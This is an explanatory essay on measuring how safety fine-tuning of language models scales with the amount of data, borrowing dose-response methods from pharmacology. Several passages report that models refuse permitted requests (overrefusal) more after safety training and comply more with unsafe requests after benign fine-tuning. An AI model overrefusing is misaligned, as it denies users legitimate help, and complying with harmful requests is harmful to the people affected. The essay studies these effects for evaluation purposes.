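Errors that vary with the dose are more harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that a judge's errors can depend on how training has changed a model's answers. They fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on harmless tasks, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. After training on ARC, a multiple-choice task where the correct output is a single letter, some models also answered harmful questions with a single letter. The safety classifier, Llama Guard, labelled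 many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

The measured unsafe rate rose from 27% to 49% on Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% on Qwen3-8B. Judge error probably explains at least part of the rise. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model, because very high values point to incoherent answers. They did not train on safety data, but too much safety training might also make a model's answers incoherent. The unsafe rate could then appear to rise again at high doses even though the model had not become more willing to help with harm.

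Judges also measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which checks whether an answer is harmful, with the evaluator from SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, which checks whether the model complied. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, since a model can comply with a request and still give a safe answer. On the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

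A dose-response curve based on compliance may level off higher than one based on harm, because some of the responses still counted as compliant are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked two models for political insults to use at a family dinner. The Llama model replied with a bland remark about the economy and the Mistral model with a list of insults. The SORRY-Bench evaluator counted both replies as compliance, but a Google moderation tool gave the first a toxicity score of 0.04 out of 1 and the second 0.90.

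Even with a single judge, the measured change in safety depends on which harmful questions are used. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics, its unsafe rate was well below the starting level on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts. Studies using different questions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same training made the model safer.

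### Repeated runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, because the random seed determines details such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of 14,624 harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of SORRY-Bench requests after four epochs, depending on the seed.

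The range of five values from a normal distribution is on average 2.3 standard deviations, so a range of nine points suggests a standard deviation of about four. The invented model with unsafe rates of 40%, 24% and 8% at 0, 200 and 2,000 examples has an ED50 of 250 examples. If only the middle rate varied, one standard deviation either way would move that estimate to about 140 or 455. Averaging five runs at the middle dose would narrow the range to about 195 to 325. This calculation assumes that seeds matter as much at an unsafe rate of 24% as they did near 78%, and it uses the worst case that Fraser and colleagues found.

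Even a single model gives varying results if its answers are sampled at random. Temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable next token. Fraser and colleagues tested the same models five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One model scolded the user for a racist request in one answer and complied in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average compliance of the fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral.

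### Differences between models

In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on different mixes of safety and helpfulness data, then plotted the rate of unsafe answers against the rate of false refusals for each mix. The smaller models needed a higher proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the larger ones. The larger models were also better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones, which gave them a better balance between the two rates.

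In pharmacological terms, the smaller model needs a higher dose and has a narrower therapeutic window. Meta's plot shows the two outcomes against each other rather than against dose, so readers can't calculate an ED50 from it. Other researchers also can't repeat the measurements, because Meta's tests were internal.

Models of similar size can also respond differently to the same safety training. Li and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models are about equally large and were trained on the same safety data. After 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge, the unsafe rate on one set of jailbreaks was 1.4% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen. After 2,400 examples from WildJailbreak, it was 33.1% for Llama and 10.7% for Qwen. Which of the two models needs less safety data therefore depends on the dataset.

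The same change in the data also raised overrefusal more in Llama than in Qwen. Li and colleagues built a second version of their mixed dataset, using a language model to choose the safety-related features that guided how prompts were selected. With this version, average overrefusal rose by 11 percentage points on Llama and by three on Qwen.

One possible reason is that Llama had already been trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions before safety fine-tuning, while Qwen was a base model without that stage. Unless we know their unsafe rates before safety fine-tuning, we cannot tell whether a difference between them after 2,400 examples reflects a different baseline, ED50 or floor.

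### A curve for each model, with shared information

Medical statisticians often have several small groups of patients, each with too few data for a reliable curve. A hierarchical Emax model gives every group its own curve but assumes that the parameters of these curves come from a common distribution. For ED50, this could be

log ED50ₘ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

where m is the group, μ is the average of log ED50 and τ is the spread between groups. With μ and τ known, the combined estimate for one group is approximately

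w · (its own estimate) + (1 − w) · μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

on the log scale, and s is the standard error of the group's own estimate.

Suppose language models have a typical ED50 of 100 examples with τ = 0.5, and a noisy experiment on a new model gives 400 with s = 1. Then w is 0.2 and the combined estimate is about 130. If the experiment were precise, with s = 0.2, the combined estimate would be about 330. If models differed widely, with τ = 2, w would be 0.8 for the noisy experiment and the combined estimate would be about 300.

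*The design of a Bayesian adaptive clinical trial of tranexamic acid* (VanBuren, Casper and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to use such a model in a trial of a drug for severe bleeding in children. The three groups of patients have injuries to the brain, the torso or both. Only about a tenth of the patients would have both injuries, so that group would gain the most from the other groups' data. The more similar the drug's effects are across the groups, the more information the model shares between them.

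For safety fine-tuning, the groups would be language models. Each model must be tested at some doses on the slope of its curve, and there must be enough models to estimate τ. Two models provide little information about how widely models vary. Pooling can also hide a real exception, such as the small Qwen model on which LoRA failed, if the data for that model are imprecise.

### Linking studies through their doses

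Dose-response network meta-analysis combines experiments that compared different treatments. Mawdsley, Bennetts and colleagues (2016), in *Model‐Based Network Meta‐Analysis*, write the log-odds of the outcome in arm k of study i as

log(pᵢₖ / (1 − pᵢₖ)) = μᵢ + f(xᵢₖ, tᵢₖ) − f(xᵢ₁, tᵢ₁)

where t is the treatment, x is its dose and arm 1 is the study's comparison arm. The function f is an Emax curve with h = 1 and no baseline, and each treatment has its own Emax and ED50.

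Every study has its own baseline μᵢ, so a study with unusually ill patients doesn't distort the comparison between treatments. The studies share the form of the curve and each treatment's parameters, though an optional term lets the treatment effect vary between studies.

Mawdsley and colleagues applied the method to 70 trials of seven migraine drugs. The range of doses was narrow and ED50 was hard to estimate, so they shared information about it across drugs, as in a hierarchical model. When they did this for both Emax and ED50, the 95% interval for the average ED50 still ran from 0.32 to 1.55 times a drug's usual dose. In another version, they could not estimate how much the maximum effect varied between drugs.

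Dose-response curves can connect studies that have no treatment in common, because every drug at dose zero is equivalent to no treatment. In *Joining the Dots*, Pedder, Dias and colleagues (2021) removed trials from the migraine data until some drugs were no longer linked, then used the fitted curves to compare them. The results agreed with those from the fuller data in 15 of 18 cases. In the other three, the remaining data could not support a sufficiently complex curve.

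Fitting an Emax curve requires at least three doses of each treatment, preferably widely spaced. Pedder and colleagues attribute the three failures partly to the lack of a zero dose.

### What safety experiments would have to report

In a network of safety experiments, a "study" would be one language model tested with one list of prompts and one judge, and the treatments would be datasets. The baseline μᵢ would absorb how hard the prompts are, how strict the judge is and how safe the model was at the start. We would add a random term for each training run and fit the unsafe and overrefusal rates together. The ED50s would be on the log-odds scale, so they would not be comparable with those from our fits to rates.

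Giving each test its own baseline can't resolve every disagreement between tests. On Llama, switching from the full WildJailbreak dataset to the full TRIDENT-Edge raises the log-odds of overrefusal by 3.1 on XSTest but lowers them by 0.5 on FalseReject. A model that assumes one effect for both tests would estimate an average that fits neither. *Is more better?*, an analysis of cancer trials, fitted Emax curves for toxicity and tumour response separately within each study because the studies' patients and outcome definitions were too different to pool.

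Published safety experiments also rarely contain all the data that pooling needs, as four of the more detailed ones illustrate.

| Experiment | Zero dose? | Doses above zero | Safety outcome at each dose | Overrefusal at each dose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Yes | 6 | Average harmfulness score | Yes, on 50 prompts |
| Li and colleagues, first sweep | No | 7 | Unsafe rate | Yes |
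| Guan and colleagues, original pairs | Yes | 10 | Unsafe rate | No |
| Kim and Kim | No | 4 | Unsafe rate | Yes |

Researchers also usually run such experiments only once because of the cost, according to Fraser and colleagues. The experiments in the table share few models, datasets or tests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* and other papers reuse Bianchi and colleagues' design, but a reused dataset makes two studies comparable only if their training recipes are similar enough to count as the same treatment.

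A statistical model will still produce estimates when such links are missing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a joint analysis of nine AI agent benchmarks, explains that these estimates can come from prior assumptions, which can't replace the missing evidence. It also explains that more tasks reduce the error from the choice of tasks, but that averaging out differences between benchmarks requires more benchmarks. By the same reasoning, adding prompts to XSTest would not make up for having tested on XSTest alone.

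A small experiment could show whether ED50 varies more between models or between datasets, if every run used the same two overrefusal tests and the same judges. Testing two models on two datasets, with three doses above zero and three seeds, would take 36 training runs, some of them only a few dozen steps long. With safety data alone, the zero dose is the original model and needs no training.

### Where the drug model fits badly

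Some curves turn back, as overrefusal in the Manacá runs may have done, and an ordinary Emax curve can't follow them. Huang and Gajewski (2020), in *Comparison of hierarchical EMAX and NDLM models in dose-response*, study a version with an extra term for each dose:

θ_d = φ₁ + φ₂ν_d / (ν_d + φ₃) + ψ_d

Here θ_d is the log-odds of success at dose strength ν_d, and the first two terms form an Emax curve. The terms ψ_d allow departures from that curve. They have a normal distribution centered on zero and must sum to zero, so they stay small unless the curve fits poorly.

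In an invented overdose example, success rose to 78% at a middle dose and fell to 9% at the highest, and the model's intervals covered all the observed rates. But when the ψ terms account for most of the fit, φ₃ is no longer the dose that gives half of the effect. One training run per dose is also too few to distinguish a real bend from random variation between seeds. Another option is to fit a different curve. *Exercise modalities and dose-response associations with anxiety and depression in postmenopausal women* compared Emax with several alternatives and kept a quadratic curve, which can change direction.

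The order of training is missing from the drug model too. A thousand safety examples count as the same dose whether they come before 20,000 ordinary instructions, after them or mixed in. For two steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the final weights differ between the two orders by approximately

η² (H_b g_a − H_a g_b)

where g_a and g_b are the gradients for the two batches, and H_a and H_b describe how those gradients change as the weights move. The difference is tiny for one pair of small steps, but it grows with the square of the learning rate and can build up over a long run. Kumar and colleagues' training from easy to hard pairs is not a clean test of order, because their method also changed the reference model between stages. A direct test would train on identical examples in several orders and compare both refusals and overrefusal.

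Fine-tuning also differs from a drug in that its effect doesn't wear off with time. A drug with a half-life of eight hours falls to an eighth of its concentration in a day, so a patient needs repeated doses to maintain the effect. A model's weights stay the same after training ends, so extra epochs change the model again from its current state instead of renewing a faded effect. However, a developer can undo fine-tuning exactly by restoring an earlier checkpoint or removing a LoRA adapter, which a doctor can't do with a drug.

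Further training can remove the effect. In all four combinations of model and dataset that Fraser and colleagues tested, training on harmless instructions made the model substantially more willing to fulfil unsafe requests. When they trained Llama on the same questions with answers it had written itself, compliance rose far less, and with one dataset compliance initially fell. This resembles Xie and colleagues' finding that safety data in a model's own words damages reasoning less.

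Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened during the first two epochs of training on harmless data and then improved. Between the original model and its most accurate checkpoint, the unsafe rate rose from 9% to 17% for Llama-3.2-1B trained on yes/no questions, but fell from 27% to 8% for Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics.

Protecting safety during later training can reduce capability. SafeLoRA, a method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, estimates which weight changes made the original model safe and adjusts a new adapter to fit them. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary LoRA scored 68.5% on mathematics with an unsafe rate of 6.9%. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint scored 67.8% with an unsafe rate of 3.2%, while the safest scored 49.7% with an unsafe rate of 2.5%. If customers will fine-tune a model, its developer would have to test it both before and after such training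 to choose the safety dose.
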